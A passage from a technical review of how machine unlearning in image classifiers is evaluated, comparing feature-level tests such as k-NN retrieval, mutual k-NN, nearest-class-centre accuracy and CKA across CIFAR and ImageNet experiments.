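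Lee and colleagues also removed the 100 ImageNet classes closest to CUB. The retrained network's accuracy fell to 22.8% on CUB, close to the 23.9% in the first study, but was 80.5% on Office-Home, slightly above the original network's. Whether a tester sees an effect therefore depends on whether the test data resemble the removed classes.

In the same experiment, contrastive unlearning scored 46.7% on CUB and the researchers' own method, Erase at the Core (EC), scored 45.5%. Both are above the original network's 43.0%, so by this measure they are further from the retrained network than the original is. After unlearning the bird-like classes, the features were slightly better at telling birds apart, which might be because both methods keep training on the retained classes.

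The test doesn't work in every setting. With Swin-Tiny, an image Transformer, the original and retrained networks both scored 74.4% on CUB. Both started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes most of ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, so the "retrained" network had very probably seen the forgotten classes before. Lee and colleagues dropped the test for networks trained on CIFAR-100 because even the original network scored below about 5% on the outside datasets, near chance.

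### Retrieval for a single image

In the experiment that removed the classes closest to Office-Home, Kim and colleagues took one Office-Home image corresponding to a forgotten class and showed its five nearest neighbours under the original network, the retrained network and the network unlearned by pseudo-labelling. The pseudo-labelled network returned neighbours similar to the original network's, while the retrained network returned different ones. This example agrees with the k-NN scores.

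Lee and colleagues published a similar figure for a Rottweiler, one of the 100 random classes the network had to forget. They compared the original network, the retrained network, EC, and DELETE, which is based on distillation. DELETE returned the same five images as the original network in a different order. EC returned the same first image as the retrained network, and both returned a Labrador retriever second, where the original network returned a black-and-tan coonhound.

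The first image retrieved was a Rottweiler for all four networks, including the one that had never trained on Rottweilers, so a neighbour from the forgotten class doesn't prove that a network has retained information about that class.

Each of these figures illustrates a conclusion the researchers had already reached, using a single query they chose, and another photograph might give a different result. The figures also include only one retrained network. Two networks retrained from different seeds may well return different images for the same query, and without knowing how often that happens, we can't judge whether an unlearned network's list is unusually different from a retrained network's.

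### Mutual k-NN

To go beyond a single query, one can measure how much two networks' neighbour lists overlap on average. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used such a score to study whether networks trained on different data, such as images and text, come to represent the world in similar ways. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the k images closest to image i under network A, the score over n images is

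$$\text{mutual k-NN}(A,B) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \right|$$

The overlap score is 1 if every list has the same members as its counterpart and 0 if no list shares a member with its counterpart. An image doesn't count as its own neighbour, and a fixed rule has to break ties, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) specifies.

Suppose a gallery holds three cats and three dogs, and k is 2. The lists for the three cats might be:

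| Query | Original | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | Cat 2, Cat 3 | Cat 3, Cat 2 | Dog 1, Cat 2 |
| Cat 2 | Cat 1, Cat 3 | Cat 3, Dog 2 | Dog 1, Dog 2 |
| Cat 3 | Cat 2, Cat 1 | Cat 2, Cat 1 | Dog 2, Dog 3 |

The original and unlearned networks share 2, 1 and 2 of the three cats' two nearest neighbours, so their score is 5/6, or 0.83. The unlearned and retrained networks share 1, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.33. The original and retrained networks share one neighbour in total, for a score of 0.17. By these scores, unlearning has moved the cats slightly towards where retraining would put them.

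The score ignores the order of the neighbours in a list and their distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) treats this as the score's main feature, because two networks can place the same images near each other but at different distances. Huh and colleagues started using the score after they found only a very weak trend of alignment between their networks with CKA. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it takes all the images into account, including those that are far apart.

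Unlearning researchers do not appear to have adopted mutual k-NN, though it would suit tests of forgetting because it responds to local changes that linear CKA could miss.

### Nearest class centre

Gao and colleagues tested the forgotten class directly. They computed the mean features $\mu_k$ of every class, including the forgotten one, and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean:

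$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_k \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert$$

If cat images still form a cluster, most of them lie closest to the cat mean, so the rule labels them correctly whatever the final layer outputs.

The idea comes from neural collapse, the tendency of a fully trained classifier to give all images of a class almost the same features. In a collapsed network, the class means also spread out at equal angles, each class's weights in the final layer point towards its mean, and the network's predictions agree with the nearest-centre rule. Unlearning can break that agreement by changing either the features or the weights.

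The researchers used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. When forgetting a single class, they averaged over all ten choices of class on CIFAR-10 and over five on each of the other datasets. The share of forgotten-class test images that the rule labelled correctly was:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
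| Retrained | 47.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.6 | 73.2 | 57.6 |
| Random labelling | 80.3 | 87.2 | 69.2 |
| UNSIR | 62.7 | 71.0 | 59.2 |
| SCRUB | 55.3 | 72.4 | 60.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 52.0 | 41.4 | 37.6 |

(NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. UNSIR first trains the network on noise designed to impair the forgotten class and then repairs the damage with retained images.)

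On CIFAR-10, SalUn has 0% forget accuracy at the output, but the forgotten class is as compact as before, and its score is 47 points above that of the retrained network. Random labelling also leaves most of the cluster in place. As it ran on the airplane class, output accuracy fell to zero within the first few iterations, while nearest-centre accuracy stayed high throughout. NegGrad+ and SCRUB come much closer to the retrained network.

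On the other two datasets, the test hardly distinguishes the original network from the retrained one. Their scores on CIFAR-100 differ by 4.6 points, which is less than the spread between choices of class (about 9 points for the retrained network and 12 for the original). On Tiny-ImageNet, the retrained network scores 11 points higher than the original, so a high score there can't be a sign that a network has retained the class.

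A likely reason is that the retained classes form tight clusters far apart, and images of an unseen class fall into the space between them. The mean of the unseen class lies there too, so it is the nearest mean for most of the class's images, even if they are widely scattered. The rule reveals this scatter only when similar classes have means nearby, as happens when several classes are removed together. With 10 classes of CIFAR-100 removed, the original network scored 75.7% and the retrained one 43.2%. With 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet removed, they scored 65.0% and 44.3%. Random labelling scored 62.2% in the first case, well above the retrained network, and 42.7% in the second, slightly below it.

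SalUn and random labelling also score higher than the original network on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A network has to recognise a class to give random answers for it and correct answers for all the others, so training on random labels may itself create a cluster. If so, some of what the test detects comes from the unlearning and not from the original training.

Pretraining also weakens the test. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The original network scored 98.2%, and the one retrained without three CIFAR-10 classes scored 94.5%.

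#### How the final layer hides a cluster

To find out how a network can keep the cluster and still never predict the class, Gao and colleagues measured the distance between the direction of each class's weights $w_k$ and the direction of its mean:

$$\left\lVert \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert} - \frac{\mu_k-\mu_G}{\lVert \mu_k-\mu_G\rVert} \right\rVert$$

Here $\mu_G$ is the average of all the class means. The value is 0 if the two directions are the same and 2 if they are opposite. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, the value stayed low for the retained classes and rose sharply for the forgotten one.

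They also derived what gradient ascent combined with training on the retained classes would do to the final layer of a perfectly collapsed network whose features stay fixed. At the optimum, the weights of the forgotten class k and of any retained class i satisfy

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\,\mu_i + \beta\,\mu_k$$

with α, β and γ between 0 and 1. The cat weights now point directly away from the mean of the cats, while the weights of every other class turn slightly towards it. A cat's features lie at that mean, so by angle "cat" is the worst possible match and the network never chooses it. The features have not moved, but only because the proof assumes so. The measurements suggest, however, that real methods do rely heavily on such a change in the final layer.

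Gao and colleagues remove that freedom by replacing the final layer's weights with the class means, which they recompute after every pass through the data, and letting the unlearning method change only the features. With UNSIR on CIFAR-10, nearest-centre accuracy for the forgotten class fell from 62.7% to 9.3%, far below the retrained network's 47.1%, and retain accuracy remained at 91.8%. Random labelling hardly made the network forget the class once it could no longer rely on the final layer. Nearest-centre accuracy for that class was 82.0%, slightly higher than without the remedy, and the network still labelled 80.7% of the class correctly at the output.

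### A retrieval test for the forgotten class

A tester could combine these procedures into a test that uses many images of the forgotten class and needs no outside dataset. For cats in CIFAR-10, it might run as follows:

1. Take the 1,000 cat photographs in the test set as queries and all 10,000 test photographs as the gallery.
2. Find the k nearest neighbours of each query under θo, θu and several networks retrained from different seeds.
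3. For each network, record the share of neighbours that are cats.
4. Compute mutual k-NN between θu and each retrained network, and between each pair of retrained networks.
5. Repeat the test with queries from the retained classes, to check for damage.

If θu resembles a retrained network, its cat share should fall within the retrained networks' range, and it should agree with them about as well as they agree with one another. Yong and colleagues apply this standard to features in general and also check whether the change from θo to θu matches the change that retraining produces. A high overlap between θu and θo is not enough to show that θu retains information about cats, because θu started from θo's weights and probably shares many neighbours with it for dogs and trucks too.

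The choice of k determines whether the test compares individual photographs or whole classes. Suppose two networks both separate cats perfectly from everything else but order the cats at random. With k = 10, their neighbour lists for a cat would share about 1% of their members on average, since each network picks 10 of the 999 other cats. With k = 999, the lists would be identical. Neural collapse makes this a practical problem, because when all cats lie almost at one point, tiny differences determine which ten come first. The share of cats among the neighbours is 100% for both values of k, so it is a more stable measure of whether the networks still group the class together.

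A very large k makes any two networks look alike. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that mutual k-NN approaches 1 as k approaches n, the number of images in the gallery, because each neighbour list then contains nearly every image. Two random lists share k/(n − 1) of their members on average, so a score is hard to interpret without k and n.

The size of the gallery can also change the conclusion. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 pairs of images and captions, and found that better language models agree more closely with vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* extended the gallery to up to a million pairs and found that the trend weakened. In a small gallery, the nearest image to a tabby may be the only other striped animal. A larger gallery contains many close candidates, so the networks have to agree on finer details.

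The contents of the gallery matter just as much. If it contains no cats, every neighbour comes from another class, and the test shows only which retained classes the cats resemble. If it contains only cats, the test, like forget-set CKA, can't show whether the cats' representations now lie among the dogs'.

Nearest-neighbour tests also require a choice of distance measure. Kim and colleagues use cosine distance, which ignores the length of the feature vectors, while Gao and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which depends on it. The two give the same ranking for vectors scaled to length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, but otherwise the rankings can differ. Adding the same vector to every image's features leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but changes the angles, so the cosine neighbours may change even though the final layer could cancel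 the shift by adjusting its biases. Subtracting the gallery's mean features first, as CKA does, avoids this.

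## CKA results from large-scale unlearning on ImageNet

Kim and colleagues' k-NN scores come from a larger benchmark that also measures CKA. They posted it in March 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. They wanted to find out whether unlearning methods that look good on small datasets and output-level tests still look good on a large dataset when you examine the model's features.

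The benchmark tests nine methods for removing 100 to 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes: gradient ascent, random labelling, pseudo-labelling, SalUn, fine-tuning, DUCK, SCRUB, contrastive unlearning and SCAR. The main network is a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The researchers also tested two networks that start from pretrained weights, Swin-T (a small image Transformer) and ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional design). All the experiments remove whole classes from image classifiers, so they don't cover the typical privacy request, in which one person wants a few photographs removed and the class stays.

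### High output scores and unchanged features

Kim and colleagues combine the output-level results into a single score called AGL, where higher is better and the maximum is 1. With 100 random classes removed from the ResNet-50, DUCK scored 0.96 and pseudo-labelling 0.94, so by this measure both methods had nearly solved the problem.

Measured by CKA, all nine unlearned networks were more similar to the original network θo than to the retrained network θr. Gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn had low similarity to both, which fits their poor k-NN accuracy. Kim and colleagues concluded that current methods fail either by ruining the features or by changing little except the final layer.

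These CKA scores are computed mostly on images from outside the forgotten classes. If 100 of 1,000 equally large classes are removed, only 1% of the entries in an ImageNet Gram matrix compare two forgotten images, and 18% compare a forgotten image with a retained one. With 300 classes removed, the shares are 9% and 42%. The three outside datasets have their own classes, although CUB shares some photographs with ImageNet. A low score therefore suggests that the features changed broadly, but the score could in principle stay high even if the features of a few classes changed a lot.

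### Why training can stop at the final layer

Kim and colleagues also compared ordinary unlearning with a version that changes only the final layer. The restricted version cannot alter the features, so its CKA with θo is exactly 1 at the layer before the classifier. This comparison supports their view that the methods with good output scores take a shortcut. The network can meet the training objective by changing the classifier, without reorganising its features.

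The shortcut provably exists for pseudo-labelling. Lowering the biases of all the forgotten classes far enough makes θo assign every forgotten image to its highest-ranked retained class, which is the label the method trains on. The edited network then has 100% accuracy on the new labels, and its features are unchanged.

The gradient shows why training would tend to leave the features alone after such an edit. For an image with features φ, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

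$$\nabla_{\phi} L = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\, w_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class k, $w_k$ is that class's list of weights in the final layer, and $t_k$ is 1 for the label used in training and 0 for every other class.

If the tabby has logits of 9 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes, the network gives cat a probability of 95% and dog 5%. Pseudo-labelling trains the network to predict dog, so the gradient with respect to the features is large, close to $0.95\,(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}})$. Lowering the cat bias by 15 raises the probability of dog to 98% and makes this gradient about fifty times smaller. In real training the final layer and the features change together, so the features move somewhat before the gradient shrinks. How far they move depends on which part of the network adapts faster.

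Gradient ascent has the opposite problem. It raises the loss for the label "cat", so $t_{\text{cat}}$ is 1 and the cat term in the gradient has size $1 - p_{\text{cat}}$. This is 0.05 while the network still gives the tabby a 0.95 probability of being a cat, and close to 1 after it has stopped predicting "cat". The push on the features is then about twenty times stronger, even though the intended change has already been made, and it continues until someone stops the training, which may explain why the features are damaged.

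Random labelling uses the same loss as pseudo-labelling, and in this benchmark both methods train only on the forget set, but random labelling might label two nearly identical tabbies "teapot" and "canoe". No final layer can produce both labels from nearly identical features, so the network can fit them only by moving the features of similar images apart. SalUn also trains on random labels but updates only a selected part of the weights.

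That probably explains much of the difference between an almost unchanged network and a badly damaged one, though the methods' training settings may also differ. The damage is not inevitable, since random labelling kept retain accuracy at about 93% in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

### A combined score, and how the original network does on it

Kim and colleagues combine their two feature tests into a score called AGR:

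$$\mathrm{AGR} = (1 - \text{k-NN gap}) \times \mathrm{CKA}(\theta_u, \theta_r)$$

The k-NN gap is the absolute difference between the k-NN accuracies of θu and θr, written as a fraction and averaged over the outside datasets. The CKA term is also an average. An unlearned network would score 1 if its features were as useful as those of the retrained network and related the images to one another in the same way. Both factors require a retrained network, so researchers can use AGR to compare methods, but an owner who is using unlearning to avoid retraining can't compute it.

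With random classes, DUCK has an AGR of 0.85, pseudo-labelling 0.84, fine-tuning 0.81 and contrastive unlearning 0.78. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing what a network would score if nobody had tried to unlearn anything. The published results include the k-NN accuracy and CKA of the original network, so it is possible to work this out. Its k-NN accuracy differs from the retrained network's by 3.0, 6.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three datasets, an average of 3.83. Its mean CKA with the retrained network is 0.846. Therefore

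$$\mathrm{AGR}(\theta_o) = (1 - 0.0383) \times 0.846 \approx 0.81$$

This calculation uses the researchers' data, but they do not report the result. By their measure, leaving the network unchanged does as well as fine-tuning, better than contrastive unlearning, and only slightly worse than pseudo-labelling and DUCK.

Dividing each published AGR by its k-NN factor gives the approximate CKA with the retrained network, and helps to explain the tie:

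| Network | Mean k-NN gap (points) | AGR | Implied CKA with retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 3.8 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| DUCK | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

(The AGR of the original network and the last column are calculated. Rounding in the published AGR scores makes the last column uncertain by about 0.005.)

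Fine-tuning brings k-NN accuracy much closer to the retrained network's but lowers CKA, and the two changes cancel out. Contrastive unlearning also improves the k-NN factor, but its drop in CKA outweighs that gain. Pseudo-labelling has the same k-NN gap as the original model and a slightly higher CKA. None of the four methods changes CKA by more than about 0.05.

AGR does penalise heavy damage. Even if gradient ascent had a perfect CKA with the retrained network, its k-NN gap of 38 points would limit its AGR to 0.62. The limits for random labelling and SalUn are both 0.64, and the actual scores of all three must be lower because their networks do not resemble the retrained one. But, at least with random classes, AGR is bad at separating a method that works from no method at all. An output-level test can separate them, because the original network still labels 79% of the forgotten images correctly.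 The two kinds of score therefore have to be read together. Even then, an edit to the final layer alone scores well on both, because it can raise AGL while leaving the earlier layers unchanged, and a method can get a high AGR by changing nothing.

### Removing classes that resemble the test data

The original model scores high without any unlearning because the forgotten classes were chosen at random. In that setting, Kim and colleagues found that the original and retrained networks already have a CKA similarity of about 0.88, a little above the average used in the calculation. The 900 remaining classes have much in common with the forgotten ones, which fits the finding in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* that images of an unseen class get features close to those of the seen classes.

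This is why the researchers also removed the classes most similar to an outside dataset. In that setting, an unlearned network has to differ substantially from the original to match the retrained network.

The k-NN results suggest that similar classes make a better test than random ones. With random classes, the original network's average k-NN gap alone limits its AGR to 0.96, before CKA is included. With 100 similar classes, the gaps are 14.2, 19.5 and 3.4 points, and the limit falls to 0.88. Most of the drop comes from Office-Home and CUB. On DomainNet-126, the original network could still score up to 0.97, so even similar classes hardly test forgetting there.

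The scores fall further as more similar classes are removed. For pseudo-labelling, the k-NN gaps give these upper limits on AGR, again by calculation:

| Dataset | 100 similar classes | 300 similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| CUB | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The retrained network loses much of its ability on these datasets and the pseudo-labelled network loses almost none, so the two become less alike. Part of this difference may arise because a network retrained without 300 classes has about 30% fewer images to learn from, which would probably weaken its features somewhat whichever classes were missing. For 100 classes, the comparison with random removal largely rules out this explanation, because the retrained network does 11 points worse on Office-Home and 13 points worse on CUB when the 100 missing classes are similar than when they are random.

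Removing similar classes does not help AGR separate retained knowledge from damage. Pseudo-labelling scores above the retrained network on all three datasets, and contrastive unlearning scores below it. Yet both have an average k-NN gap of 8.7 points across the datasets, which gives them the same k-NN factor of 0.91.

### Does closeness to the original mean the class is still there?

An unlearned network θu may be more similar to θo than to θr even if it has forgotten the classes, because it starts from the weights of θo and unlearning usually makes only a short series of changes to them, whereas the retrained ResNet-50, θr, starts from new random weights. Even if θo and θr had trained on exactly the same images, their CKA would probably be below 1. The comparison thus mixes the effect of the forgotten classes with the effect of a new random seed.

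Separating the two requires the CKA between two networks retrained without the forgotten classes. Kim and colleagues report how much their results vary over five runs, but not this value.

A simple model shows how much depends on it. Since CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices, treat each matrix as a sum of parts that are at right angles to one another:

- S is what any network learns from the retained classes.
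- F is what the forgotten classes add.
- N is the set of accidental features that come from one particular seed, and it has the same size for every seed.

The original network is then $S + F + N_1$, and a retrained network is $S + N_2$. A perfectly unlearned network loses F and keeps everything else, so it is $S + N_1$. It has no trace of the forgotten classes but still has the accidental features of θo. Working out the three cosines gives

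$$\mathrm{CKA}(\theta_o, \theta_r) = \mathrm{CKA}(\theta_o, \theta_u) \times \mathrm{CKA}(\theta_u, \theta_r)$$

In this model, the last factor is also the CKA between two retrained networks. The left-hand side is 0.846 in the ImageNet results, so each possible value for two retrained networks fixes what a perfectly unlearned network would score:

| CKA between two retrained networks | Perfectly unlearned network and θr | Perfectly unlearned network and θo |
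|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

If two retrained networks agree at less than 0.92, a network that had forgotten perfectly would still be closer to the original. Their agreement is probably between 0.85 and 1, because two retrained networks should agree at least as well as an original and a retrained one, so it could fall on either side of 0.92. That threshold is only rough, since real Gram matrices won't split so neatly into three parts and 0.846 is an average over datasets, but the general problem doesn't depend on the exact number.

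The same gap affects how AGR should be read. If two retrained networks agree at 0.90, then about 0.90 is the best score a method can realistically reach. DUCK's 0.85 would be roughly 40% of the way from doing nothing to that maximum, compared with 20% of the way to 1. Training a second ImageNet network without the forgotten classes would take a lot of compute, but it would not be unreasonable for a benchmark, and Yong and colleagues retrained ten networks in their smaller experiments.

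Some of the benchmark's conclusions don't depend on that number. A new seed can't explain why gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn have features unlike those of both θo and θr, especially when their k-NN accuracy has also collapsed. The case against pseudo-labelling is also strong, because when the forgotten classes resemble the test data, its k-NN accuracy stays high while the retrained network's falls. Greater similarity to θo is much weaker evidence against fine-tuning and contrastive unlearning, because those networks may have kept information about the forgotten classes or only the accidental features of the network they started from.

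In the Swin-T and ConvNeXt experiments, the researchers followed Jeon and colleagues and started both the original and the retrained models from weights trained on ImageNet-21K. Random initial weights therefore explain less of the difference between the two models. However, as in Lee and colleagues' test of Swin-Tiny, the starting weights already reflect most of the forgotten classes. *Suppression or Deletion*, a study of 12 unlearning methods, found that information about forgotten classes could largely be restored even from networks retrained from pretrained checkpoints. An unlearned Swin-T could match its retrained counterpart closely and still have detailed features for every forgotten class. This makes the ResNet-50 results the better test of forgetting, despite the uncertainty about seeds.

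## Single-class experiments calibrated against repeated retraining

The ImageNet benchmark did not establish how similar two retrained networks are to each other. Retraining takes much less compute on CIFAR-10 with only one class to forget, so a few groups have retrained enough times in that setting to find out.

### The Representation Unlearning Score

Le and colleagues call their overall score, the harmonic mean of retain-set CKA and a forgetting term, the Representation Unlearning Score (RUS):

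$$\mathrm{RUS} = \frac{2\,\Phi_f \,\mathrm{CKA}_r}{\Phi_f + \mathrm{CKA}_r}$$

As before, the forgetting term $\Phi_f$ is the forget-set CKA if the reference network is θr, and 1 minus that value if it is θo.

The POUR experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained until it labelled 99.99% of its training images correctly, and were repeated three times. Fine-tuning and a method called FCS could use the retain set, while the other methods, including POUR-D, had only the forget set. POUR-D is the version of POUR that changes the whole feature extractor, by training it to reproduce the projected features that POUR-P gives for the forgotten images.

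| Network | Forget-set CKA with θr | Retain-set CKA with θr | RUS, reference θr | RUS, reference θo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| FCS | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| POUR-D | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Boundary Expand | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
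| DELETE | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Random labelling | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

The original network, before any unlearning, has a RUS of 0.42 with θr as the reference. Of the six methods that use only the forget set, only POUR-D scores higher, by 0.05. Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expand, which shift the network's decision boundaries, tie with the original, and the other three score lower. POUR-D's gain is larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.01, but smaller than the 0.34 gain from fine-tuning. Le and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of their ranking because it needs the retain set, which a model's owner may no longer have.

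The retrained network's 1.00 comes from comparing it with itself, so it gives no idea of how high another network could realistically score.

Le and colleagues find that the two versions of RUS follow a similar trend. Both rank POUR-D first among the methods without the retain set, but much of the remaining ranking differs. Gradient ascent scores 0.79 with θo as the reference, not far below the retrained network, but scores lowest with θr. FCS moves from last among the methods to second. These differences arise because any change to the features of the forgotten class lowers their CKA with θo, whether or not retraining would have made the same change. POUR-D even scores slightly higher than the retrained network.

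On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, this problem is worse. The network was a vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and Le and colleagues trained only its final layer, both originally and when they retrained without the forgotten class. The original and retrained networks therefore have identical features, so the retrained network's RUS must be 0 with θo as the reference. On the internal test set, POUR-D scored 0.63 and fine-tuning scored 0.05. In this experiment, a method scores higher by moving the forgotten class's features away from where retraining leaves them.

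The CIFAR-100 results, which use θr as the reference, are the hardest to reconcile with a successful method. The original network and FCS both had the highest score, 0.68, and POUR-D scored 0.65. (The table gives fine-tuning 0.67, but its two CKA values, 0.57 and 0.76, are the same as POUR-D's and have a harmonic mean of 0.65.) By this measure, leaving the network unchanged matches retraining at least as well as any of the methods, even though the unchanged network still labels 92% of the forgotten class correctly.

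Le and colleagues attribute the high CKA between the original and retrained networks to CIFAR-100's classes being more entangled, which they say makes forgetting harder. RUS also seems to have little room to rise. The original and retrained networks have a retain-set CKA of only 0.78, although 99 of the 100 classes are the same for both, so much of the difference probably comes from the random seed. If a second retrained network also had a CKA of 0.78 with the first on both the retain and forget sets, its RUS would be 0.78, only 0.10 higher than that of doing nothing.

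### Ten retrained networks

Le and colleagues chose CKA because it is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, which they consider among the main differences that random training produces between networks. If these were the only differences, two retrained networks would have a CKA of 1. Yong and colleagues measured a CKA of about 0.80 between retrained networks on images of a forgotten class.

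They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without the airplane class, each with a different seed. This took 3,519 seconds in total, just under an hour on one A100 graphics processor, and the same ten networks served for all seven unlearning methods. They also retrained one more network and kept it out of the group as a check, since a sound test should find nothing wrong with it. The table gives each network's average CKA with the ten:

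| Network | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget-set CKA | Retain-set CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.4 | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Held-out retrained | 0.0 | 98.7 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 96.9 | 0.630 | 0.891 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 98.4 | 0.627 | 0.915 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 84.3 | 0.443 | 0.750 |
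| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 97.9 | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 27.6 | 0.017 | 0.044 |

Five of the seven methods have good accuracy on both sets, and their forget-set CKA ranges from 0.087 to 0.630. SCRUB has the best accuracy of all, but its features for airplanes are less like those of a retrained network than the original's are. (A linear probe, which tests whether the class can still be read from the features, puts SCRUB closest to retraining.)

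A low score can mean that a network has kept most of the original's arrangement of the airplanes, or that it has rearranged them in a way that retraining does not. The first would explain why the POUR and SSD networks score close to the original. Amnesiac scores far lower than the original, so it must have rearranged the airplanes. Training on random wrong labels would do this, as it probably did in the ImageNet benchmark.

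#### The decision rule

To decide whether a score is too low for a retrained network, Yong and colleagues work out how much retrained networks differ from one another:

1. Ten networks form 45 pairs. Compute CKA for each pair, and take an interval that covers the normal variation. For forget-set CKA it runs from 0.777 to 0.836.
2. Draw networks at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and compute the interval again from the new group. Do this 10,000 times, a procedure that statisticians call bootstrapping.
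3. For each unlearned network, record how often it falls outside the interval. If it does so at least 95% of the time, the verdict is "detected". If it does so at most 5% of the time, the verdict is "no signature". Anything in between is "inconclusive".

Drawing whole networks rather than pairs matters because the 45 pairs are not independent. Each network belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual network affects a fifth of the scores.

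On forget-set CKA, all seven methods fell outside the interval in 100% of the resamples, while the held-out retrained network did so in 0.09%. On retain-set CKA, the verdict for POUR-P was "inconclusive". Its score of 0.915 is just inside the main interval of 0.914 to 0.936, but it fell outside in 67% of the resamples because the ends of the interval depend on which networks are drawn.

A score far outside the interval is good evidence that the network differs from retrained ones, at least those trained by the same recipe, but a score inside it does not show that the network has forgotten anything. The original network has forgotten nothing, yet its retain-set CKA of 0.916 is also inside the main interval, because retain-set CKA detects damage to the other nine classes and the original network has no such damage.

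A tester can also make the rule easier to pass by using a cruder measure or a training recipe whose results vary more from seed to seed.

Yong and colleagues found the same gap in forget-set CKA on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and related signs of mismatch with a larger ResNet-50 and a small vision Transformer. In those settings they compared each method with only one retrained network, so they treat the results as qualitative. The calibrated conclusions apply only to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

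### The direction in which features move

CKA between θu and θr ignores the route by which a network got there. Yong and colleagues therefore also compare the change that unlearning makes with the change that retraining makes. For a set of images S, they take the average features before and after:

$$\Delta^S_{o \to u} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \phi_u(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \phi_o(x)$$

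They compute the same shift for each retrained network and report the cosine of the angle between the unlearning shift and the retraining shift. The cosine is 1 if the shifts point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They also report the length of the unlearning shift divided by the length of the retraining shift.

| Network | Cosine, forget set | Length ratio, forget set | Cosine, retain set | Length ratio, retain set |
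|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained | 0.96 | – | 0.54 | – |
| SCRUB | 0.93 | 1.1 | −0.28 | 4.6 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.88 | 1.2 | −0.28 | 4.6 |
| SSD | 0.88 | 1.3 | −0.34 | 2.6 |
| POUR-D | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| POUR-P | 0.82 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Amnesiac | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| UNSIR | 0.70 | 1.7 | 0.14 | 7.3 |

They conclude that the methods move forgotten images in roughly the right direction but handle retained images badly. The cosines support this only if they are compared with a baseline. All the shifts start at the same point, the average airplane features of θo, so they point partly the same way even if they end in unrelated places. If the average features of θo, θu and θr had equal lengths and were at right angles to one another, the cosine would already be 0.5. UNSIR's 0.70 is therefore unimpressive, as expected for a network that now gets most retained images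 wrong.

The same reasoning changes how to interpret the retain-set cosines. Suppose removing airplanes had no systematic effect on the other classes, and the average retained features of the original and retrained networks differed only by random variation between seeds. Two retraining shifts would then share only the random part of θo, and their cosine would be about 0.5. The interval for the retrained networks, from 0.44 to 0.65, is consistent with this. An unlearning method that barely changed the features of the retained images would have a tiny shift in no particular direction, with an expected cosine near 0. The rule would mark it as "detected" because it failed to reproduce the effect of a new seed.

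The length ratios are better evidence of a problem. SCRUB moves the average features of the retained images 4.6 times as far as retraining does, although its accuracy on those images is excellent. The two POUR versions move them about as far as retraining does.

The held-out retrained network received one "inconclusive" verdict, on the forget-set cosine, where it fell outside the interval in 18% of resamples. Its value of 0.956 is close to the upper end, 0.960, so it probably fell outside because it was too similar to the other retrained networks. A tester should check whether a network lies above or below the interval before calling the result a failure.

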